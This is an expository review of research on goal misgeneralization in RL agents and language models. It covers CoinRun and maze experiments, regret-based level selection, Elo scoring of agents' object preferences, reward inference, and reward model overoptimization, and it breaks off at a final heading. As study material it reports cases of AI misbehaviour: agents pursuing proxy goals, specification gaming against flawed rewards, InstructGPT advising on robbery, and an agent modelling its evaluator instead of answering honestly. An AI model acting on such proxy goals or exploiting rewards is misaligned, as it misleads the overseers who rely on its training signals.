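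Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes in during tuning. They record how badly the model predicts each training answer just before it learns from it, subtract the average error of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test), summed over the n training examples.

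Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i when it first sees that example, and L_test is the finished model's average error, both in bits. Imagine two models that learn a yes-or-no task from 1,000 examples and finish without errors. Both start by guessing, which gives an error of 1 bit per answer. If one predicts perfectly after 10 examples and the other after 500, their totals are 10 bits and 500 bits, though their scores before and after tuning are identical. The first looks more like a model that already had the ability and only needed tuning to bring it out.

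A low total still doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show in toy models that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. In tests for goal misgeneralization, tuning necessarily supplies some information of this kind, because the model has to learn which goal the designers meant. A CoinRun agent can learn from one level with the coin on the left that "go right" is wrong. A good tuning test would need to count this information about the goal separately from what the agent learns about how to see or reach coins.

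*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that avoids tuning altogether. It measures a system's abilities in controlled tasks, works out the best that a system with those abilities could do, and compares this with what the system actually does. For the coin, this would mean testing separately whether an agent can tell levels with a coin from levels without one. The method depends on splitting the task into abilities that can be tested individually, which is easier for a maze than for open-ended conversation.

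### Several goals, or none

The other half of the definition relies on behaviour alone to identify goals, so it has the same ambiguity as the CoinRun and maze experiments. Rajcic and Søgaard make a more general objection, asking how an observer could distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

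The agent with the anti-expert shows that this is a practical problem. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as "follow the red agent". But in the Cultural General Intelligence Team's experiments, when the bot vanished halfway through an episode, the agent continued along the route it had been shown, whether the route was right or wrong. "Follow the red agent" cannot describe what the agent did after the bot vanished. "Visit the spheres in the order you were shown" fits its behavior both with and without the bot. The two goals would also lead to different behavior if, for example, the bot wandered off without touching any more spheres.

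This ambiguity hardly affects the classification, because the definition only requires that *some* other goal fits, and both of these goals lead the agent into negative reward. It matters more for prediction, since the two goals would lead to different behaviour in situations the researchers haven't tried. Requiring a non-trivial task also helps rule out empty descriptions such as "do whatever this model does", although the observer must decide what is trivial.

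Sometimes the researchers could not find a goal that fitted a model's behavior. They guessed that a language model used to summarizing news might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent facts when it summarized essays that had none. They recall in their post that it did sometimes make up facts, but mostly seemed to be doing "weird stuff" rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. They therefore didn't count it as an example, though a model like this may be just as unreliable as Gopher with its redundant questions.

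Because of this selection, the examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Monster Gridworld also took a lot of adjustment. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, and the researchers stopped this by making the monsters faster. The Gopher example worked immediately, and the anti-expert example came from an agent that other researchers had trained for another purpose.

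### Was InstructGPT's feedback correct?

The fifth example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned from human feedback. OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would give a user detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal of being helpful whatever the request. That looks like goal misgeneralization if the training feedback favoured harmless answers.

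*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback (2022)* states that OpenAI told the people who labelled the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI reversed the priority, and its instructions listed "promoting illegal activity" among the harms. This difference between the training and evaluation standards is a specification gap.

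Shah and colleagues asked the InstructGPT researchers how labelers would have scored such answers, and the researchers guessed that scores would have varied widely between labelers. The post suggests asking whether the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the advice on robbery is goal misgeneralization; otherwise, it is specification gaming, the exploitation of a flawed reward.

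This test still leaves out the reward model. InstructGPT was trained on that model's scores, not directly on the labelers' rankings. If the labelers preferred a refusal but the reward model scored the robbery advice higher, the training reward was wrong. OpenAI could check this by scoring both answers with the original reward model.

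## Rare distinguishing levels: how much contrary evidence training needs

Randomly placing 2% of the coins changed what most CoinRun agents did, but Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares. In three maze games modelled on the earlier ones, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that could expose a wrong goal from one in ten down to one in 100,000, to find when agents stopped learning the right goal. They also tested whether a training method could find these rare levels by itself and use them more often.

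They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, if the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner also reaches the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible reward for the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, C. The share of distinguishing levels in training is α.

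The shortfall is called *regret*, and it equals the best reward any policy could earn on a level minus the reward this policy earns. If the mouse could have earned 1 but earned nothing, its regret is 1. If walls block off the cheese, its regret is 0 whatever it does, because no policy could have done better. Regret also helps make the CoinRun definition of goal misgeneralization more precise. That definition requires "low reward", but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it doesn't formally define what counts as low.

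### What a 1% share permits

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 on every level, and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy goal loses nothing on the other 99%. On the remaining 1% it can lose at most 1 per level, so its average loss is at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

If the model then moves to a setting where every level is distinguishing, the same policy may lose nearly everything.

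The first theorem generalizes this. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorem only requires that it stop at one whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in the new setting and loses more than β × C there, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in that setting. With β = 1 and C = 0.9, it loses more than 0.9.

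The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that misgeneralization is possible but not that it is likely. In CoinRun, an incentive of under 1% was apparently enough to prevent it in most agents. A share of distinguishing levels above ε doesn't guarantee safety either. If 2% of levels are distinguishing and training tolerates a loss of 0.01, a policy can still fail completely on half of that 2%.

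### Judging a policy by its worst levels

A policy that does badly only on a few rare levels can still have low average regret. *Minimax regret* training avoids this problem by judging each policy on the levels where its regret is highest. This is like a game against an adversary, an algorithm that selects levels to maximize the policy's regret. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary would select only mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The mouse's regret would rise from at most 0.01 to nearly 1, giving training a strong signal to change the mouse's behavior.

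In the ideal case this is enough to rule out goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any level or mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in the original training data. The proof doesn't depend on a particular proxy goal, so it also covers proxies nobody has thought of.

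It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than just minimizing reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried minimizing reward, and in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary collected for the corner maze were unsolvable. The mice learned so little from them that they did badly even in ordinary mazes.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot tell levels apart. If two levels look identical but one rewards going left and the other rewards going right, every policy has an average regret of at least one half on an equal mixture of the two. The adversary can keep selecting this pair even after the agent has nothing more to learn from it, so the agent gets no practice on levels where it could still improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that training stalls in this way and proposed a refinement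 that lets learning continue on the other levels.

### Three mazes and three ways to choose levels

All three games take place on a grid of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and in a random place in distinguishing ones.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, but reaching the dish also ends the episode. Non-distinguishing levels have the cheese on the dish, and distinguishing levels place them independently.
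- In Keys and Chests, the reward is for opening chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

For each game, the researchers trained agents with α between 0.00001 and 0.1, plus comparison runs at 0 and 1, and tested them on distinguishing levels.

The ordinary training method, domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed mixture and trains on them with PPO. The other two methods use an adversary. One, a form of prioritized level replay called PLR⊥, keeps a store of 4,096 levels on which the policy seems to have high regret. It alternates between sampling new random levels as candidates for the store and training the policy on stored levels. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so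 ACCEL could multiply distinguishing levels only after ordinary sampling had supplied the first.

Both methods require the policy's regret, which depends on the best reward available on each level. That reward is usually unknown in practice, so the researchers estimated regret by taking the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level during training and subtracting the current policy's average reward. For comparison, they also computed the best reward exactly. In the cheese mazes this only requires finding the shortest path, but in Keys and Chests it requires checking 21,600 possible collection orders.

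### Where training stopped working

With ordinary training, mice misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods mostly needed less. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regrets worked in all three games at every positive share tested, including one level in 100,000.

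That last result is striking because distinguishing levels are so rare. If the agent gets a new level every 128 steps, ordinary training for 200 million steps in one of the cheese mazes includes only about 16 of them at this share. Distinguishing levels were heavily over-represented among the levels the adversaries selected, except in Keys and Chests with the practical estimate, so the improvement probably comes from finding and repeating them.

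In a further experiment, ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely. The method then worked even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture, because the edits supplied the missing evidence. Someone still had to let edits change the cheese's position, but they could have done this without suspecting that the mouse might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

The thresholds depend heavily on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers marked the dish's position in six layers of the network's input and the cheese's position in only one, to encourage the mouse to learn about the dish. When they marked the dish only once, all the methods were fairly robust even with a small share of distinguishing levels. The 1% figure therefore partly reflects how conspicuous they made the dish.

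Training length also matters. When one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, mice in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped misgeneralizing if ordinary training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less. Even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long on the same hardware, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain their advantage.

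Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked learning more closely in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, they placed the cheese at random in 60% of levels and in the corner in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there, and only later went straight to the cheese. Each of the first two stages lasted a long time. If training had ended in the second, the mouse would have seemed to misgeneralize despite the large share of contrary evidence.

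Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. For an idealized learner, a simple policy gives way to a more complex one with lower regret when

n / log n > Δλ / ΔG.

Here n is the number of episodes, Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG is the difference in average regret. On their measure of complexity, corner-seeking policies scored about 126 and cheese-seeking ones about 329. With a complexity difference of 200, the switch comes after about 20,000 episodes if the corner-seeking policy's average regret is 0.1 higher, and after about 250,000 if it is only 0.01 higher. Making distinguishing levels ten times rarer shrinks the difference in regret about tenfold, so by this formula the agent needs slightly more than ten times as much training. How closely real training follows the formula is an open question, but the formula suggests why a threshold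 measured after 200 million steps isn't a fixed property of the game.

A model can also switch only partly from one goal to the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained mouse from each setting in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. Mice from runs with more distinguishing levels, or with better training methods, generally succeeded in more positions, but some still failed in isolated spots. An average score can hide where a mouse fails, because a mouse that always gets the cheese in half of the maze may score the same as one that gets it half the time everywhere.

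### When the regret estimates are wrong

Keys and Chests produced the clearest failure of the regret-based approach. With the practical estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The problem is that the regret estimate uses the agent's own record as the best available reward. Suppose a good player could open three chests in a level with many keys, but the mouse spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it still opens one each time, its estimated regret is zero, while its real regret is about 2. The adversary then has no reason to keep this level, even though the mouse needs to train on it. In the cheese mazes, the mouse can raise its record by finding the cheese by luck, but it is much less likely to open several scarce chests that way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's extra flexibility made the problem worse by giving it more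 ways to optimize for the misleading estimates.

Exact regrets fixed the problem in this game, so the difficulty is in measuring regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found the same difficulty in work unrelated to misgeneralized goals. In *No Regrets*, they tested two widely used estimates of regret on a robot navigation task and found that both tracked how often the agent succeeded, not its regret. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates failed mainly because the agent predicted its own reward poorly. The estimate used in the mazes avoids this problem by using measured rewards, but it still fails if the agent has never done well on a level.

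Their alternative is to train on levels that the agent solves only sometimes. They score each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so the score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a level the agent never solves scores zero, even if a solution exists. This would be a serious drawback with a mouse that always runs to the corner. Every level where the cheese is out of its way would score zero, so the method would ignore the most informative levels.

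Estimates can also err in the other direction. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), they may overemphasize tasks in which the agent does badly because of randomness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that is better at identifying challenging levels.

### Checking that the mouse is competent

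To check that low-scoring mice weren't simply bad at mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two further measurements on each trained policy.

The experiments first measured each mouse's ordinary reward on non-distinguishing levels. The reward was high in both cheese games for every method and every value of α. It was also high in Keys and Chests, except in the comparison runs at α = 1, where the mice had never seen a level with few keys and many chests.

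They also scored each policy on the proxy goal in the distinguishing levels, but never used this score for training. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, the mouse gets 1 point the first time it reaches the corner. This *proxy return* was high where the ordinary reward was low, so mice that missed the cheese could still find their way through a maze.

The check is more convincing for some goals than for others. In Keys and Chests, the count of keys carried replaces the proxy score, and a mouse that wanders aimlessly through a maze with ten keys will also pick some up. Even in the corner maze, a high proxy return doesn't show exactly what the mouse has learned. The second-stage policy that Elliott and colleagues describe would often reach the corner, but "go to the corner" doesn't fully describe its behaviour, because it also changes its route to pass through the cheese when it can.

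### What the method takes for granted

If the reward is wrong in the rare levels, the guarantee fails, and regret-based training could do more harm than ordinary training. A policy that behaves as intended would earn a low reward in those levels, so its measured regret would be high. The adversary would keep selecting those levels, which ordinary training would rarely include, and training would push the policy away from the intended behaviour.

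Developers must also be able to train on distinguishing levels. That is easy in a maze, where a program can put the cheese anywhere, but some distinguishing situations may not come up until a model is in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses such a case, in which a fallible evaluator rewards an agent for honest answers. Even if every evaluation during training is correct, the agent may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. The two goals lead to different answers only when the evaluator makes a mistake, so training without such mistakes includes no distinguishing cases.

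The experiments also depend on knowing what the proxy goal is. The training methods need only the reward and an estimate of regret, but the researchers had to know which levels were distinguishing to set α, and they had to write the proxy goal as a second reward to calculate the proxy return. A mouse with some other unintended goal, such as staying close to walls, could score badly on both the cheese and the corner and look incompetent. A test that records the mouse's choices between pairs of objects does not require anyone to guess the proxy first.

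## Choices between pairs of objects: measuring preferences without naming the proxy first

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put trained agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. The researchers did not have to name a proxy goal beforehand, but they still had to choose the objects.

The agents trained with PPO in random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for each step before that. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then trained copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which brought the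 total to 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

The test used 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs. Some of the objects had a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes. Each of the 298 agents played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes. Brown and Young recorded how often each agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

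### From choices to scores

A list of 276 percentages is hard to interpret, so Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system best known for rating chess players. Each object A gets a score V_A, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Brown and Young also give "neither" a score, which they set to zero. Suppose an agent reaches a red cross first in 60 episodes, a black ring first in 20, and neither in 20. The ring is level with "neither", so it also scores 0. The cross beats each of them by three to one, so it scores about 191, the difference that corresponds to a 75% chance of being chosen over either one.

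Now suppose the same agent prefers a blue plus to the red cross, again by three to one. The plus scores about 382, and the model predicts that the agent will choose it over the black ring by nine to one, or 90% of the time. If the agent instead chooses the ring more often, no set of scores can fit all of its choices. The scores summarize the agent's preferences well only if those preferences are coherent in this sense.

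### How coherent the choices are

To test for coherence, Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, calculated scores from three of them and predicted the choices in the fourth. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, whereas guessing would be right in about half. Training did not require this consistency, because the reward never depended on a choice between two desirable objects.

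The figure leaves out near-ties, pairs in which the agent's two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. It also counts only whether the direction of each preference was predicted correctly, but the predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average. Since every object in a held-out pair also appeared in many of the other pairs, the test shows that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, but not that its scores would extend to unfamiliar objects.

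An agent can also rank objects consistently for a simple reason, such as heading for whatever stands out most from the background. The ranking doesn't show whether the network represents a goal internally, so researchers investigate that separately by probing its activations.

Researchers disagree about how much a similar result shows for language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a single scale of values predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar object that such a scale is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met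 this standard in 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The standard is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. The maze experiment has no equivalent test, but one could gradually fade an object from red to black and check that the agent's preference for it changes steadily.

### Goals left over from the first stage

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all the objects with a given feature. After one stage of training, shape generally influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the pattern depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

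Agents often kept their first-stage goals after the second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Brown and Young generally found the same when they compared training sequences that differed only in one feature of the first goal. Second-stage training did little to penalize the old preference, because in a maze whose only object is a red cross, an agent that would also pursue blue diamonds earns as much reward as one that would not.

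If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature became stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross learned a much weaker preference for crosses if it had already trained on another red object than if it started with the red cross, probably because it could already earn the reward by going to red things. In some of these sequences, performance didn't even drop when the goal changed. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Once a light reliably predicts food, an animal learns little about a sound that is added later.

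The order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less attracted to crosses if they encountered them in the second stage rather than the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Simulating what training does to preferences

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training sequence alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

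1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape.
2. Describe the agent by ten numbers, w, which start out equal. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S sets how fast the agent learns about each feature, and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. Convert values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A first is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
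4. Simulate a training stage by adjusting w in 100 small steps, each of which increases p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. This second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
5. For a second stage, keep the w from the first and repeat the fourth step with the new goal.

The matrix S, the number τ and the starting value of w together have 57 adjustable parameters. Brown and Young fitted them to the observed choices, using the same values for all agents.

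Without a distractor, a stage that runs to completion stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The change in w is then

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the amount by which the goal's value still falls short, so an agent that already values the goal highly learns little. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, that their values start at zero, and that training stops when the goal's value reaches 2. The calculation gives:

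| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins. Red and cross split the remaining 1, while diamond keeps its old value. This calculation reproduces the persistence of old goals, the weaker learning about new features and the effect of order. If the two goals share no feature, the order makes no difference.

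The fitted matrix also accounts for the difference between crosses and diamonds. Starting from zero, it attributes about two thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but only about 44% of a red diamond's.

Brown and Young measured the errors in the predictions by the KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, so lower numbers are better:

| Method | Fitted on three quarters of sequences, tested on the rest | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
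|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices require 7,152 numbers and still leave an error of 0.092. If 0.092 is taken as the lowest achievable error, the method achieves a little over three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing on training sequences left out of the fitting.

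The comparison with the last stage alone is good evidence that an agent's history matters, but the evidence for simulating the stages in order is weaker. Ignoring the order made almost no difference in the first test, although it did more harm when the method had to predict two-stage training from one-stage examples. The order of training does affect agents, but it explains only a small part of the differences between them.

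### Colour or shape?

The preference for shape seems to contradict the earlier gem-and-line test by Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated that test with more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes, with pure-coloured objects that were always visible. They attribute most of the preference for colour to how computers encode it.

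The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by using either the red or the green grid. If it relies on the green grid, it can't see a red line on a black background, but it can see a yellow gem. The agent will then go to the gem because the gem is bright in the green grid, as objects of some other colors would be too.

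If this is right, a green line should attract some of the agents that ignore a red one, and it did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. With black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line.

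The explanation is incomplete. A pure red line appears in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it not to misgeneralize. But when those agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about as many pursued the line as pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

The two sets of results are compatible if "colour" and "shape" are too broad as categories. Even among Brown and Young's agents, red had more influence than the diamond shape. The objects also differed in size. In the largest of the original mazes, an object shrank to between one and four coloured pixels, which left little shape to learn, while Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for the gem persisted in the simpler mazes, where the shapes were visible. The experiments also used different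 networks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

The random seed can affect an agent's preferences, which makes single agents hard to interpret. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence. Their averages over many sequences should be fairly robust, but a second agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross might have different preferences from the first.

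### What choices leave open

An agent can reach an object by accident, as with the coin in CoinRun. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made one of the two objects invisible, an agent still touched it first about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so they treated 80% as a full preference. The ceiling is probably different in Brown and Young's mazes, but any such ceiling distorts the scores. If an agent always pursues A over B and B over C, but accidents limit both rates to 80%, the Elo model predicts that it will choose A over C 94% of the time, even though accidents would limit that rate to 80% too.

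An agent that avoids one object can appear to prefer the other. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have treated the other line as a wall and gone around it.

The choice of test also limits which goals an experiment can distinguish. Brown and Young's episodes ended at the first object, so an agent that only ever pursues one cross would score the same as one that would keep collecting them indefinitely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved how much ambiguity of this kind remains even with infinite data. Observing the agents in a second kind of task would help, since the two would behave differently in a maze with ten crosses.

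### Inferring a language model's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this approach from choices between objects to behaviour in general. In *IR³*, which is separate from their coding experiments, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the reward used to train a language model by comparing the model's answers before and after that training.

For each prompt, they took one answer from the trained model and several from the original. They then trained a separate network to give each answer a score R, so that the trained model's answer would score highest. The probability that the network assigns to answer i being the trained model's is

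P(i) = e^(R_i) / Σ e^(R_j), summed over all the answers to that prompt.

With only two answers, this is the Elo model's logistic rule on a different scale. In the ideal case, the difference between two answers' scores measures how strongly training favoured one over the other. If training made one answer eight times as likely and the other twice as likely, their scores differ by log 4, or about 1.4.

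Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five known reward models. The recovered reward agreed with the real one on 84% to 88% of pairs of answers. They also retrained the original model on the recovered reward. GPT-4 chose the retrained model's answers over those of the model trained on the real reward 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean it chose each equally often.

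These results are good evidence that the method can recover a training reward from behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can measure a learned goal that differs from that reward. The method was judged by whether its measurements agreed with the training reward, but if a model had learned a different goal, an accurate measurement would disagree with the reward. To test whether the method can measure such a goal, researchers would need a model known to have learned a proxy goal, and prompts on which the proxy and the reward favour different answers.

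The comparison also cancels out whatever the two versions of the model have in common. If an earlier stage of training gave the model a goal and the latest stage didn't change it, both versions will act on it, so the recovered reward won't include it. Brown and Young's agents show that such leftover goals can be substantial.

Beigi and colleagues aim only to recover a reward that explains what training changed, not necessarily the exact one used. Their method can infer this reward without anyone naming a proxy, but to find the parts of it that encourage cheating, they need about 100 to 500 examples of answers already known to exploit the reward.

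A reward can also fit the observed answers but still be a bad guide to new ones. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a range of rewards that could explain how a language model had learned to avoid toxic text. They divided their data into five rounds and narrowed the range after each one. A new model trained on the average reward from the first round avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text, including the fragment "Edit.And....". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward had.

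## Reward model overoptimization: a second reward model in place of human judgement

The maze researchers assumed that the training reward was correct. Gao and colleagues started with a reward they knew was flawed and measured what happened as they optimized language models against it increasingly strongly.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already shown overoptimization using human judges. It trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to train several policies, some optimized much more strongly than others. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization made the summaries better. With heavier optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

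Because the differences are often small, plotting this rise and fall precisely would take too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead.

### One reward model learns from another

The *gold model* in this experiment is a reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally built for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and Gao and colleagues labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained *proxy models* of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score without using it in the optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxies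 because real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

The gold scores are on a scale where the initial policy averages 0 and one unit is a standard deviation. One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

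In this experiment the gold score is the truth by definition, even though most people would presumably prefer the sponge to the pothole. Gao and colleagues measured a specification gap between two reward models. Their results don't show how much people would approve of the answers, or that the policy has learned a new goal. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score can fall even though the policy doesn't change and so cannot have learned one.

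### The two curves

Individual questions like the riddle give erratic results, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R is close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes the initial gain from optimizing, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain later. The researchers found these formulas by fitting various curves to their data, rather than deriving them from a theory. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

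Each formula implies a peak, where its slope is zero:

- For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. The gold score is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the d and four times the KL divergence of the peak.
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β · exp(α/β − 1). The gold score is back to zero at exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the d and 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

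Take some invented coefficients for best-of-n, α = 0.6 and β = 0.15. The peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n converts this to about 147 answers:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
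| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. The peak is also quite flat, so a developer who uses 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only 0.03. With these numbers, overoptimization by best-of-n mostly wastes computing power until n becomes enormous.

For reinforcement learning, suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, which are again invented values. The gold score peaks at 0.74, where d = e², or about 7.4, and the KL divergence is 55 nats. Because of the exponential, the location of the peak is very sensitive to β. If β falls by a tenth, to 0.09, the KL divergence at the peak nearly doubles, to 106 nats.

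### From 1,000 answers to 60,000

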